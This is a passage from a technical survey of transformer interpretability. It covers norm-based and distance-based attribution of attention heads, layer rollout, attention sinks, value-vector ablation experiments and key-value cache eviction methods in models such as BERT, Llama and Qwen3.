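| What the measure includes | BERT-base, mean | BERT-base, range | RoBERTa-base, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 45.0–100% | 95.8% |
| Norms of weighted vectors | 85.2% | 4.9–100% | 84.4% |
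| Attention weights, assumed equal residual | 48.6% | 22.5–50.0% | 47.9% |
| Norms, real residual | 22.3% | 2.0–65.7% | 19.6% |
| Norms, real residual, normalisation | 18.8% | 1.3–61.3% | 16.2% |

The middle row follows Abnar and Zuidema (2020) in assuming that the residual connection and the heads have equal influence. This assumption halves the 97.1% and caps any result at 50%. With the real residual vector, the ratio is less than half as large.

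Dividing by s(y) shortens both parts equally, so it doesn't change the ratio. The drop from 22.3% to 18.8% must therefore come from the gain γ or from subtracting the mean, and the researchers attribute it to the gain.

The ratio was also low in other models and on other datasets. Across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, the mean ratio was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. On three other datasets, the original model's ratio was between 18.3% and 18.6%. Models with fewer layers mix more in each layer. The ratio was 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, and 14.9% in BERT-large, which has 24.

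The ratio depends on the arbitrary zero point of BERT's value vectors. Moving that point would change the context part, because most of the attention goes to other tokens. The agreement between seeds suggests that training usually produces similar zero points.

Kobayashi and colleagues say the heads add so little because high weights tend to go to short vectors, as in the 2020 results, and because f itself shrinks its input. They estimated that the heads' combined transformation scales a random vector by 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, but by 1.86 in BERT-tiny. The factor was 1.30 in RoBERTa-base, which still had a lower mixing ratio than BERT-base, so a low ratio doesn't require f to shrink its input. Averaging probably contributes too, since vectors from many tokens partly cancel.

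### What this means for a head that looks busy

A ratio of 22.3% means that the context part is about 29% as long as the own part. If all 12 heads contributed equally long vectors at right angles to each other, each vector would be only about 8% as long as the own part. A head can therefore give a token high attention weight, and even high value-weighted attention compared with other tokens in the same head, while barely changing the position it updates. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this explains why other researchers lost little performance when they replaced the learned patterns of many heads with uniform attention.

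The heads can still be important even though the average is low. Most tokens in BERT's input are visible words that the model mainly has to reproduce, so it makes sense to keep them intact. In the middle and later layers, the ratio is 19–30% for [MASK] tokens, whose words BERT has to work out from context, compared with 15–20% overall.

The mixing ratio also depends on how common a word is. In BERT-base, its correlation with frequency rank was −0.84 when the analysis included the residual connection and −0.54 when it also included normalisation, so common words took relatively more from their context than rare words did. This did not hold in the smaller models. In the four-layer BERT-mini, the correlation with both included was +0.42.

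Most recent language models normalise the input to each block instead of the sum that comes out. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes that these models leave the residual stream itself unnormalised, and its length grows with depth. A head output of a given length is therefore a smaller fraction of the stream in a late layer than in an early one. The next block divides the stream by its length before reading it, so it receives a smaller version of the late head's output. To compare heads in different layers, we need to divide their outputs by the length of the stream they join.

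### The second half of the layer

After the attention block, a BERT layer has a feed-forward network, another residual connection and another normalisation. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) carries the tokens' vectors from the 2021 method through to the end of the layer. It applies the second normalisation to each vector in the same way as the first. This produces a map for each layer, whose entries are the lengths of the resulting vectors.

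GlobEnc leaves out each token's share of the feed-forward output, because the feed-forward network is nonlinear and its output does not split into a sum over tokens. The network still has an indirect effect, because the standard deviation in the second normalisation is computed from the real total, which includes the feed-forward output.

Modarressi and colleagues found that including only the first normalisation made the maps worse than leaving out both. On a sentiment task, after combining all the layers, the maps' correlation with gradient-based importance scores was 0.73 with neither normalisation, −0.21 with only the first, and 0.77 with both. They also found that where one normalisation has an unusually large gain, the other tends to have an unusually small one, and they suspect that the two partly cancel. If so, the second normalisation may reverse part of the drop in the mixing ratio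 from 22.3% to 18.8%, which was measured before that normalisation was applied.

#### Splitting the feed-forward output

A feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so it can't bring in information from other positions. But the vector it receives already contains contributions from many tokens, and the network can strengthen some and weaken others.

The feed-forward network's output is hard to divide among tokens because the network applies its activation function to each neuron's total input. The ReLU function, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron gets 3 from one token and −2 from another, its output is 1, but applying ReLU to each token's input separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

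Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divide the output using integrated gradients. This method raises the inputs gradually from zero to their real values and adds up each input's effect along the way. Write g for the activation function, S for the neuron's total input and a_j for token j's part of it. Since g(0) = 0, the integral has a simple solution:

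a_j ∫₀¹ g′(tS) dt = a_j · g(S) / S

Each token's share of a neuron's output therefore equals its share of the input. In the example, the tokens get 3 and −2, which correctly add up to 1. With this step, the method covers the whole layer, and the tokens' vectors and a bias term add up exactly to the layer's output. The approximation is in how the method assigns credit, since a different starting point or path could give different shares with the same total.

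Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each component changed the maps as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. The feed-forward networks changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. They often strengthened links between pieces of the same word, such as "stud" and "ies", or between words in a fixed phrase, such as "soap" and "opera".

The rest of the layer undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the network was more than twice as long as the network's output. Normalisation also tended to apply small gains to the few entries where the network's output was largest. Ignoring the 1% of entries with the smallest gains reduced the network's effect from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. GlobEnc's omission may therefore do little harm to its ranking of tokens in models like these. However, the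 two decoder-only models in the study, GPT-2 and OPT, have only 117 and 125 million parameters.

### Distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, start from the same split of the attention block but replace length with distance. They had two objections to length. It ignores direction, and because it squares every entry, a few unusually large entries can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, uses the Manhattan norm ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If T_j is token j's part after the first normalisation and y is the block's output, the score is

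c_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − T_j‖₁), divided by the sum of these values over all tokens

A token scores high if the vector it contributes is close to the output, and scores zero if that vector is further from the output than the zero vector is. The resulting shares for each position are never negative and add up to 1.

We can apply the formula to the original three-token head, whose output is (0.22, 0.20):

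| Token | Weighted vector | Distance from output | Score before dividing | ALTI share | Share of summed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.08, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| B | (0.30, 0) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 41% | 52% |
| C | (0, 0.20) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 59% | 34% |

A gets nothing because it points against the output. C overtakes B because ALTI penalises a token for adding more than ends up in the output. B's first entry is 0.30, but the output's is only 0.22 after A cancels some of it. If one token adds exactly twice the output and another cancels half of that, both score zero and the shares are undefined. This should be rare in a full attention block, because the position's own part is usually long and close to the output.

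ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network. When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalisation, the results barely changed, whereas it had a large effect on GlobEnc.

### Multiplying layers together

Above the first layer, each position already holds a mixture of tokens, so a layer's map shows how much it takes from other positions, not from the original words. To trace these shares back to the input, GlobEnc and ALTI multiply the maps of all the layers:

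R = C_L · … · C_2 · C_1

Abnar and Zuidema introduced this procedure for attention weights and called it attention rollout. Each entry of R adds up the weights of all the routes from a token to a position. Suppose that in layer 2, position 1 takes 0.7 from itself and 0.3 from position 2. In layer 1, position 1 took 0.2 from token 2, and position 2 kept 0.9 of itself. Token 2's share of position 1 is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

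Small amounts of mixing add up quickly across layers. If a position keeps 81.2% of itself in each of 12 layers, only 8% of the original is sure to have stayed there throughout. The final vector can therefore draw mostly on other tokens, even with BERT's low mixing ratios.

The multiplication assumes that a layer reads a position's contents in the same proportions as they are mixed there. Suppose the vector at one position is (9, 1), where the 9 comes from its own word and the 1 from another token. Rollout assumes that 90% of what a head reads from this position comes from the position's own word. But a head whose value matrix ignores the first entry gets only the other token's part. Heads can be very selective, since each one in BERT-base discards most of the directions in its input.

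Rollout also can't represent cancellation between routes. If a token's vector arrives once directly and once with the opposite sign through another position, the two may sum to zero, but rollout still adds their positive scores.

### Decoder-only models

In a left-to-right model, multiplying attention maps across layers also concentrates the result on the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If it gets 70% of the attention at every position and the residual connection counts for half, each layer moves 35% of the remaining share to it. After 32 layers, only about a millionth is left for all the other tokens. A score based on vector length gives the first token much less in each layer, but even 2% per layer would compound to 48% over 32 layers.

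Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, saw this effect in real models. Rollout maps for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B looked much the same for different texts, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens such as the start token. To separate the routes, they expanded the product:

(A_N + I) … (A_1 + I) = I + Σ_i A_i + Σ_{i<j} A_j A_i + …

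Here A_i is layer i's attention map, averaged over its heads, and I is the residual connection. The second term covers routes that pass through attention once, the third covers routes that pass through it twice, and so on. A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion routes, of which only 32 pass through attention exactly once. The sinks were weakest in those 32 routes and became stronger with each additional pass through attention.

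Liang and colleagues also derived versions of the 2021 method and of ALTI for decoder-only models, since the originals covered only models like BERT. According to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), many recent models use RMS normalisation, which rescales a vector without subtracting its mean or adding a bias. This makes the derivation easier in some ways, because once we know the scale, normalisation just multiplies each entry by a fixed number. Some models, such as Gemma 3, normalise both before and after a block, so a method for them has to handle both steps.

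#### Tracing a prediction

GlobEnc and ALTI describe what a position's final vector contains, but not why the model prefers one word to another. ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), addresses that question for left-to-right models. At each layer, it computes how much the vector from each position raises or lowers the score of a chosen next word. It then divides that amount among the input tokens, using the product of the ALTI maps from the layers below, and adds up the results over all layers. The final scores can be negative and differ for each possible next word, but they rely on the same assumptions as rollout.

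*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) leaves BERT out of its tests of ALTI-Logit because the method would need a substantial redesign for models that normalise after each block. *LaTIM* (2025) extends token-by-token splitting to Mamba models, which don't use attention.

#### Carrying vectors instead of scores

Rollout reduces each token's part to a single number, so it has to assume what the next layer uses. Keeping the vectors avoids this assumption. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) carries a separate vector for each input token through the model, plus one for the accumulated biases. Each head's value matrix then acts on every token's vector directly. In the earlier (9, 1) example, the head that ignores the first entry would correctly receive only the other token's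 part.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters. It first runs the model normally and records the attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations. It then runs the model again with these fixed, passing each token's vector through every layer. The vectors add up exactly to the model's real hidden state, and multiplying the final ones by a word's output vector splits that word's score among the input tokens. Storing the vectors takes far more memory than storing a map of scores. For 1,000 tokens and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, the vectors at one layer contain about 4.1 billion numbers, while the map contains a million.

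DePass divides each feed-forward neuron's output differently from the 2024 method. It multiplies each token's vector by the neuron's input weights and passes the results through a softmax, which makes every token's share positive. For the neuron that gets 3 from one token and −2 from another, the shares are 99.3% and 0.7%, whereas integrated gradients would give 300% and −200%. The softmax keeps the shares from becoming extreme, but it also gives a positive share to a token that lowered the neuron's activation.

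The softmax's shares also depend on the number of tokens. A token that contributes nothing to a neuron has a score of 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so it still gets a share of the output. If one token contributes 3 and 999 others contribute nothing, the first gets only 2% of the output, although it supplied all the input. Hong and colleagues compare alternatives to the softmax in an appendix.

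Because DePass fixes the attention weights, it also credits a sink only with its own short vector, not with reducing what the other tokens add. The same is true of GlobEnc, ALTI and the other methods that split a head's output this way.

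## What happens when value vectors are removed

Splitting a head's output into one vector per token shows what the model computed. To find out what the model would have done without a given token, researchers have to change it while it runs. They can set the token's value vector to zero and keep the attention weights, delete the token so that the other weights grow to fill the gap, or replace its value vector with an average. The choice often makes only a modest difference for a token with little attention, but for an attention sink, which receives a lot of attention, the result can depend on which method they use.

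### Zeroing, deleting and replacing

A head that gives the sink attention weight α outputs αs + (1 − α)w, where s is the sink's transformed value vector and w is the average the head would compute without the sink. The factor 1 − α is the implicit gate.

| Operation | New output | How far the output moves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the value vector, keep the weights | (1 − α)w | α‖s‖ |
| Delete the token | w | α‖w − s‖ |
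| Replace the value vector with an average m | αm + (1 − α)w | α‖m − s‖ |

Zeroing the sink's value vector s leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the output barely changes if s is short. Deleting the sink rescales the other tokens' weights to sum to 1. If s is zero, deletion makes the output 1/(1 − α) times as long, where α is the sink's weight. That is 5 times as long at a weight of 0.80 and 100 times at 0.99. Replacing s with an ordinary vector m gives m the sink's large weight, so the head can no longer produce a near-zero output by attending to the sink. If m equals w, the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, replacement and deletion give the same output.

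In the three-token example, the original output has a length of about 0.30. Zeroing A's vector moves the output by 0.08, deleting A moves it by 1.51, and replacing A's vector with the plain average of all three vectors moves it by 1.22. A is therefore negligible or dominant depending on the operation. But deleting a token with a weight of 0.01 raises each of the other weights by only about 1%.

The effect of replacing a value vector with an average also depends on which tokens are averaged. The average over the first tokens of many texts should be close to the sink's own value vector, unlike the average over the tokens of one text. Replacing the sink's vector with this first-token average should therefore change almost nothing, even in a model that zeroing the vector would harm.

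Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, express the difference between zeroing and deletion with a gate g_j on each token, which can go outside or inside the softmax:

outside: y_i = Σ_j α_ij g_j f(x_j)

inside: y_i = Σ_j α_ij g_j f(x_j) / Σ_m α_im g_m

Setting an outside gate to 0 zeroes token j's value vector, but the token's key still receives attention weight. Setting an inside gate to 0 removes the token entirely, because the softmax normalization redistributes its weight among the other tokens. An inside gate g_j is equivalent to adding log g_j to the token's score before the softmax. Setting every gate to 0.5 halves the output if the gates are outside, but has no effect if they are inside.

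### Value Zeroing

Value Zeroing, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), measures how much position i uses token j in a layer of BERT. It sets j's value vectors to zero in every head of the layer, leaves all queries and keys unchanged, and recomputes position i's vector at the end of the layer. The score is the cosine distance between the new vector and the original. The method doesn't change token j itself because that would also change its query and key, and with them the attention weights.

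Value Zeroing is equivalent to norm-based analysis at the point where the heads' outputs join. Setting token j's value vectors to zero removes exactly the sum of its weighted vectors, and the length of that sum is j's norm-based score for the layer. Value Zeroing then passes the change through the residual connection, both normalisations and the feed-forward network, the last of which GlobEnc and ALTI leave out. Like any method that sets vectors to zero in BERT, it depends on a partly arbitrary zero point.

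The researchers collected 4,276 sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, and tested the method on half of them. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, they hid "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does", which depends on the cue word "pictures". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before any training on the task and 99% after training on the other half of the sentences, so it must be using the cue.

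Raw attention weights were worse than random numbers at picking out the cue. Using the lengths of the weighted vectors worked much better, but adding the residual connection and normalisation made it look as if BERT did not use the cue. Value Zeroing attributed more to the cue than the other methods did across the layers.

To check the scores against something other than grammar, the researchers trained small classifiers to read "singular" or "plural" from the hidden word's vector at each layer. This should be easier at layers that draw heavily on the cue. Across layers, the classifiers' performance correlated at 0.65 with the cue's score under Value Zeroing, 0.52 with its score under plain norms and 0.10 with its score under attention weights. These figures are for BERT before task training, and the figures afterwards are similar. BERT-base has only 12 layers, so the gap between 0.65 and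 0.52 is not strong evidence for preferring Value Zeroing to norms.

#### Comparison with blanking out words

A score that matches a linguist's expectations may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not predict the effect of removing a token. The researchers therefore blanked out each input word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct form dropped. They combined each method's scores across layers by rollout, the multiplication of layer maps described earlier, and computed the Spearman rank correlations between the combined scores and these drops.

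| Score | BERT before task training | BERT after task training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms of weighted vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms, with residual and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing scores highest in both columns, well ahead of the norms that include the residual connection (0.03 and −0.05) but closer to the plain norms (0.19 and 0.14). The residual vector belongs to the position being updated, so including it changes only that position's score for itself and leaves the order of the other tokens within the layer unchanged. Much of the fall from 0.19 to 0.03 therefore probably comes from rollout, which multiplies together maps in which each position mostly keeps its own contents. The fall isn't good evidence that the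 lengths of the weighted vectors are uninformative.

Even 0.31 is a weak correlation. Blanking out a word changes its queries and keys as well as its value vectors, whereas Value Zeroing changes only the value vectors. The comparison may also favour Value Zeroing because it is itself a removal method. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests based on erasing tokens favoured methods that also alter the input, partly because the altered sentences are unlike those in the training data.

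### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many faithfulness tests remove a group of tokens at once. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls when a method's highest-ranked tokens are removed. A large fall is good, because it means the method found tokens that the answer depends on. Sufficiency measures how much the probability falls when only the highest-ranked tokens remain, and a small fall is good.

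Suppose a model gives a film review a 95% probability of being positive. If removing the top tenth of the tokens lowers that probability to 60%, comprehensiveness at that level is 0.35. If keeping only those tokens gives a probability of 90%, sufficiency is 0.05. Ferrando and colleagues average each score over several levels, up to half of the tokens.

They used both measures to compare ALTI, which scores a token by how close its vector is to the output, with scores based on the vector's length. To isolate this difference, they replaced ALTI's usual Manhattan norm with the Euclidean norm. For BERT on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, ALTI had a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.045, compared with 0.134 and 0.18 for length. ALTI was better on both measures in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. Comprehensiveness was closest for a smaller model related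 to BERT on a grammar task, at 0.357 for ALTI and 0.315 for length.

This is good evidence that distance works better than length when both methods start from the same split of the attention block. The lengths here include the residual connection and the first normalisation, so the comparison doesn't test plain value-weighted attention. In the blank-out test after task training, norms that include these two steps did worst of all the methods in the table, while plain norms did about as well as ALTI.

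### Removing value vectors in large language models

Cunningham and Cirone ran similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, but zeroed value vectors instead of removing words. For each head, they averaged a token's score over the positions that could attend to it. They ranked these averages within each layer, set the transformed value vectors at the top or bottom of the ranking to zero, and let the changes carry through to later layers. They measured the effect on perplexity for mathematics problems from GSM8K and web pages from FineWeb-Edu, using up to 512 tokens per text.

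If a score is faithful, removing the vectors it ranks highest should raise perplexity sharply, and removing those it ranks lowest should raise it only a little. On GSM8K, value-weighted attention did better than raw attention weights, and contribution weights did better than both, in all four models. Dividing value-weighted attention by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more, but taking direction into account helped most. The ranking of the scores was much the same on FineWeb-Edu. On question-answering tests with Llama-3.1-8B, removing the vectors with the smallest contribution weights also left accuracy intact for longer.

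Contribution weights probably did better partly because the test zeroes many vectors together. The vectors' components at right angles to the head's output can cancel each other, while their components along it add up according to their contribution weights. Zeroing a single vector moves the output by exactly its value-weighted attention, so a test that removed one vector at a time might favour value-weighted attention more.

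#### When the sinks were not protected

Cunningham and Cirone excluded sinks from removal in the main test because removing them does disproportionate damage when tokens are ranked by attention weight or value-weighted attention. They classified a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the start token was above 0.95. The main result therefore applies only to non-sink tokens.

In a further test, the researchers stopped protecting sinks from removal. Attention weights rank sinks at the top, so removing the top-ranked vectors made the models collapse immediately. Contribution weights rank sinks much lower, so performance declined more gradually when vectors were removed in that order. When the researchers removed the bottom-ranked vectors instead, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early. It has several sinks, and they were rated unimportant under most of the scores.

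Cunningham and Cirone treat the collapse as a failure of attention weights because, in their view, the weights rank structural tokens too highly. By the definition of comprehensiveness, though, a collapse is the best possible result, because it means the top-ranked vectors were the ones the model most needed. Their reading makes sense if the aim is to find the words whose meaning the model uses. But for predicting the effect of removal, attention weights ranked the sinks correctly, and the other methods scored Qwen3-8B's sinks too low.

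The collapse is surprising because zeroing keeps the attention weights, and a sink's value vector is usually short. One possible explanation is that the first token can attend only to itself, so zeroing its value vector in every layer removes everything the heads would have added to its residual stream. In the early layers, this might interfere with the large "spikes" that later heads use to recognise a sink, in which case the model would lose the sink as well as the short vector.

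### Whether a sink's small vector matters

Fu and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model build its key-value cache as usual and only then zeroing the first token's stored value vector. The first token had therefore already passed through every layer intact. They zeroed the vector in all heads in one condition, and only in heads whose attention to the first token averaged more than 0.75 in the other.

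| Model and test | No change | All heads | Heads with mean sink weight above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 75.42 | 50.27 | 75.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | 74.97 | 61.02 | 76.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, BoolQ | 86.73 | 76.48 | 86.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 87.64 | 87.57 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of nine tests | 70.36 | 64.10 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 79.05 | 74.67 | 79.05 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of nine tests | 66.91 | 65.90 | 67.09 |

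The table shows that zeroing all heads lowered Qwen3-8B's average score by more than 6 points and its MMLU score by 25 points. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model lost half of its advantage over guessing. These results do not support Fu and colleagues' description of the drop as negligible. That description fits the larger model better, since its average fell by 1 point, although its MMLU score still fell by more than 4.

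The damage was also uneven across tests. Qwen3-8B's results on GSM8K hardly changed, and its score on ARC, a set of science questions, rose slightly. An experiment with only those two tests would have suggested that the vector doesn't matter.

The results for the selected heads are much better evidence. In heads that give most of their attention to the first token, the models did not need that token's value vector for these tests. The loss in the other condition must therefore involve heads that attend to the first token less. These heads may never have learned to make its value vector short, because training pushes harder for a short vector when the first token gets more attention. But no run zeroed the vector only in these heads, so the loss could also depend on changing both groups together.

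#### Scaling the vector down

Cunningham and Cirone reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They multiplied the first token's value vector by factors between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has attention sinks. Perplexity, averaged over 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, rose steadily as the vector shrank. They concluded that the sink actively influences predictions by opposing the direction that the other tokens share.

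The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Fu and colleagues | Cunningham and Cirone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layers | All | 2 to 30 |
| Heads | All, or only those with high sink weight | All in those layers |
| Timing | After the model builds the cache | While the model reads the text |
| Measure | Scores on nine tests | Perplexity |

Cunningham and Cirone changed every head in the layers they chose, so their experiment corresponds to the all-heads condition, which also harmed Qwen3-8B. This makes the measurements easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because removing the vector from every head can harm a model even if removing it only from the high-sink heads does not.

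Timing may account for some of the remaining difference. Fu and colleagues zeroed the vector after the rest of the prompt had already drawn on the original, so the change directly affected only tokens processed afterwards. Cunningham and Cirone removed the vector for every position, which also changed the first token's residual stream from layer 2 onwards. That could alter the token's keys in later layers and therefore the attention it receives. Perplexity is also more sensitive than a test score, because it changes with small shifts in probability that leave the chosen answer the same.

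The steady rise in perplexity shows that the vector affects Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, but not that its direction is the reason. Shrinking the vector weakens its opposition to the other tokens and also removes any fixed bias it supplies. Rotating the vector without changing its length would test the role of direction. Replacing it with its average over many texts would test whether the model uses anything specific to the current text.

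### Pruning the key-value cache

Early cache eviction methods used only attention to choose which tokens to delete. H2O adds up all the attention a token has received so far, while Scissorhands counts only attention from recent positions.

In *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) proposed multiplying these totals by the norm of the value vector. Their method, VATP, measures the vector before the output matrix is applied and uses the Manhattan norm, which worked better than the Euclidean norm. In a model with 128 numbers per value vector, storing the norms takes 1/256 as much memory as the cache.

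They tested VATP on 16 English tasks from LongBench, a collection of tests with long inputs, keeping half of the cache. It beat H2O on 12 tasks with Llama 2 7B and on 12 with Vicuna 7B, a model derived from Llama. It beat Scissorhands on 13 and 14. Averaging the published scores over the 16 tasks shows the size of the gains:

| Model | Full cache | H2O | H2O with norms | Scissorhands | Scissorhands with norms |
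|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

Discarding half of the cache lowered scores by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. Multiplying by the norm raised them by 0.4 to 1.6 points, recovering between 48% and 78% of the loss. The gains were uneven across tasks. For Vicuna with H2O, two-thirds of the gain came from one question-answering task and one few-shot task (a task with a few worked examples in the prompt).

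#### Why VATP needs an exception for sinks

VATP always keeps the first few tokens, whatever their scores. Without this rule, it could discard the sinks because their value vectors are so short. The three-token example shows what would go wrong:

| Token | Attention weight times norm | How far deletion moves the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 1.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A has the lowest score and would be deleted first, although deleting it does by far the most damage. For B and C, whose weights are small, the score is close to the actual effect of deletion. Weight times norm measures the effect of zeroing a token's value vector, which approximates deletion well only when the token has little attention to redistribute. The exception for the first tokens corrects for this if all the sinks are among them. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe note that Llama 2 often has a second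 sink at the first period or line break, which may come after those tokens.

Protecting the sink tokens from removal also limits how useful the norm can be, because it then only helps to choose among ordinary tokens, whose value vectors differ much less in length.

#### Later scores that use the norm

Several later methods still multiply attention by the value vector's norm. *AhaKV* (2025) uses the squared norm, but first averages it over neighbouring tokens, because raw norms vary sharply between tokens and would break up continuous passages of text. This averaging should also raise a sink's near-zero norm towards those of its neighbours, making the method less likely to evict the sink. *DepthKV* (2026), which gives different layers different shares of the cache, defines H2O's score both with and without the norm. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses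 value vectors in eviction during generation, when the model discards tokens in batches.

*SelKV* (2026) adapts VATP's observation to models in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, which VATP did not support. It averages the scores of the heads that share a set, then keeps a token if any set selects it, up to the layer's limit. In *Attention Output Projection Importance Score for Key-Value Eviction*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) also add value vectors to the ranking, arguing that attention weights alone ignore part of what determines the output.

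*KVCompose* (2025) reports that value norms differ between tokens by a factor of up to about 100, and for that reason tested multiplying attention by the norm. It concluded that attention alone was a reliable and simpler score for its method. The method adds an average over all heads to each token's score, which may blur differences in norm that matter within a single head. Still, the result shows that weighting attention by the norm does not guarantee a better choice of tokens, even when norms vary widely.

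#### Scoring deletion directly

Other methods estimate the effect of deletion directly. *ReST-KV* (2026) scores a token by the error in the layer's output after the token is removed and its attention is redistributed to the remaining tokens. A token with a long value vector can therefore be safe to discard if the remaining tokens closely reproduce the original output.

*DropKV* applies its deletion formula to the last few queries and adds up the results:

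score_j = Σ_t (p_j / (1 − p_j))² ‖a − v_j‖²

Here p_j is the token's attention weight for query t, a is the head's average for that query, and v_j is the token's value vector, all before the output matrix. In the three-token example, with one query and no output matrix, the score is the square of the last column in the table above, so token A ranks first without any special rule for sinks. The factor p/(1 − p) grows without limit as the weight approaches 1. For a sink with 99% of the attention, this factor is 99, or 99² once squared in the score, even if the sink's value vector is zero.

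Attention from past queries may not predict future attention, so *ValueDiff* assumes that future attention will be even across the cached tokens. The factor p/(1 − p) is then the same for every token, and deleting the token whose value vector is closest to the average changes the output least. *ValueDiff* is meant for newer models with weak sinks, where it finds that value vectors offer a more varied signal than keys. In a model with a strong sink, the assumption of even attention would be badly wrong for the sink token, which matters most.

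#### How much a better choice can gain

When a method discards many tokens, the error depends on the whole group. *MomentKV* writes the full output as a weighted average of the output from the kept tokens, y_R, and the output from the discarded ones, y_E:

y = (1 − e) y_R + e y_E

Here e is the discarded tokens' total share of attention. Deletion leaves only y_R, so the error is e‖y_R − y_E‖. If e is very small and the discarded tokens' value vectors are not very long, the error is small, and a better choice of tokens to discard could reduce it only slightly.

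This fits the results of *Trust the Mass* (2026), which searched for better sets of tokens to keep. The best sets it found closed a median of only 2 to 5% of the gap between its baseline rule's output and the full-cache output. Larger gains were possible mainly where the discarded tokens had received much of the attention. The paper measured these gains in the attention output, not in task scores, where one missing fact can decide an answer.

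Gu and colleagues trained gates inside the softmax to learn which tokens to keep. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, gates trained on next-word prediction settled at nearly the same value for every token. Equal gates cancel in the softmax, so the model behaved as if it had none, and the gates were useless for ranking tokens. With a quarter of the cache, the model scored 4.33 on RULER, compared with 70.01 with the full cache. Fixing the gates at 1 for sinks and recent tokens, and making all the others share a small fixed total, raised the score to 44.86. Training the gates to match the full-cache model's predictions raised it to 58.86, and dividing the cache among heads according to their attention raised it to 67.60.

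They also grouped the discarded tokens by content and stored one average key and one average value for each group in their place. The softmax gives each average a weight that depends on the current query, which restores some of both the attention share and the direction lost by deletion. Gu and colleagues report that this worked far better than a separate memory outside the softmax, which has to estimate the attention share indirectly. With a quarter of the cache, the full method scored 90.14 on RULER and 46.03 on LongBench with Qwen3-8B, compared with 93.86 and 47.39 for the full cache.

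## Reading a head's function from weights and values together

Researchers often name an attention head after its attention pattern. If a head mostly attends to the preceding token, they call it a previous-token head, and if it gives most of its attention to the first token, they call it a sink head or a dormant head. But heads with nearly identical attention maps can do quite different things.

### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

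A sink appears in an attention map as a vertical stripe. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes two mechanisms that can produce the stripe, the no-op and the broadcast. In a broadcast, the sink's value vector has an ordinary length, so the head adds roughly the same vector at every position.

The researchers first trained a small two-layer model on a broadcast task. Each input consisted of 32 random vectors. The vector with the largest component along a fixed direction was the source, and the model had to add a rotated copy of it to every position. After training, both layers gave more than 90% of their attention to the source, so from the attention weights alone, both appeared to be spreading it.

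To check, the researchers kept the attention weights and replaced the source's value vector with the one from another input. In the second layer, this moved the outputs most of the way to those the other input's source would have required, reducing the error against that target from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, the same swap reduced the error only to 1.87. But setting the first layer's source value vector to zero raised the error on the original task from 0.05 to 4.37, so that layer supplied something the model needed other than the copy itself.

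#### Diagnostics for vision transformers

The paper then examines vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token that can attend to all the others. It uses two measurements to distinguish the mechanisms.

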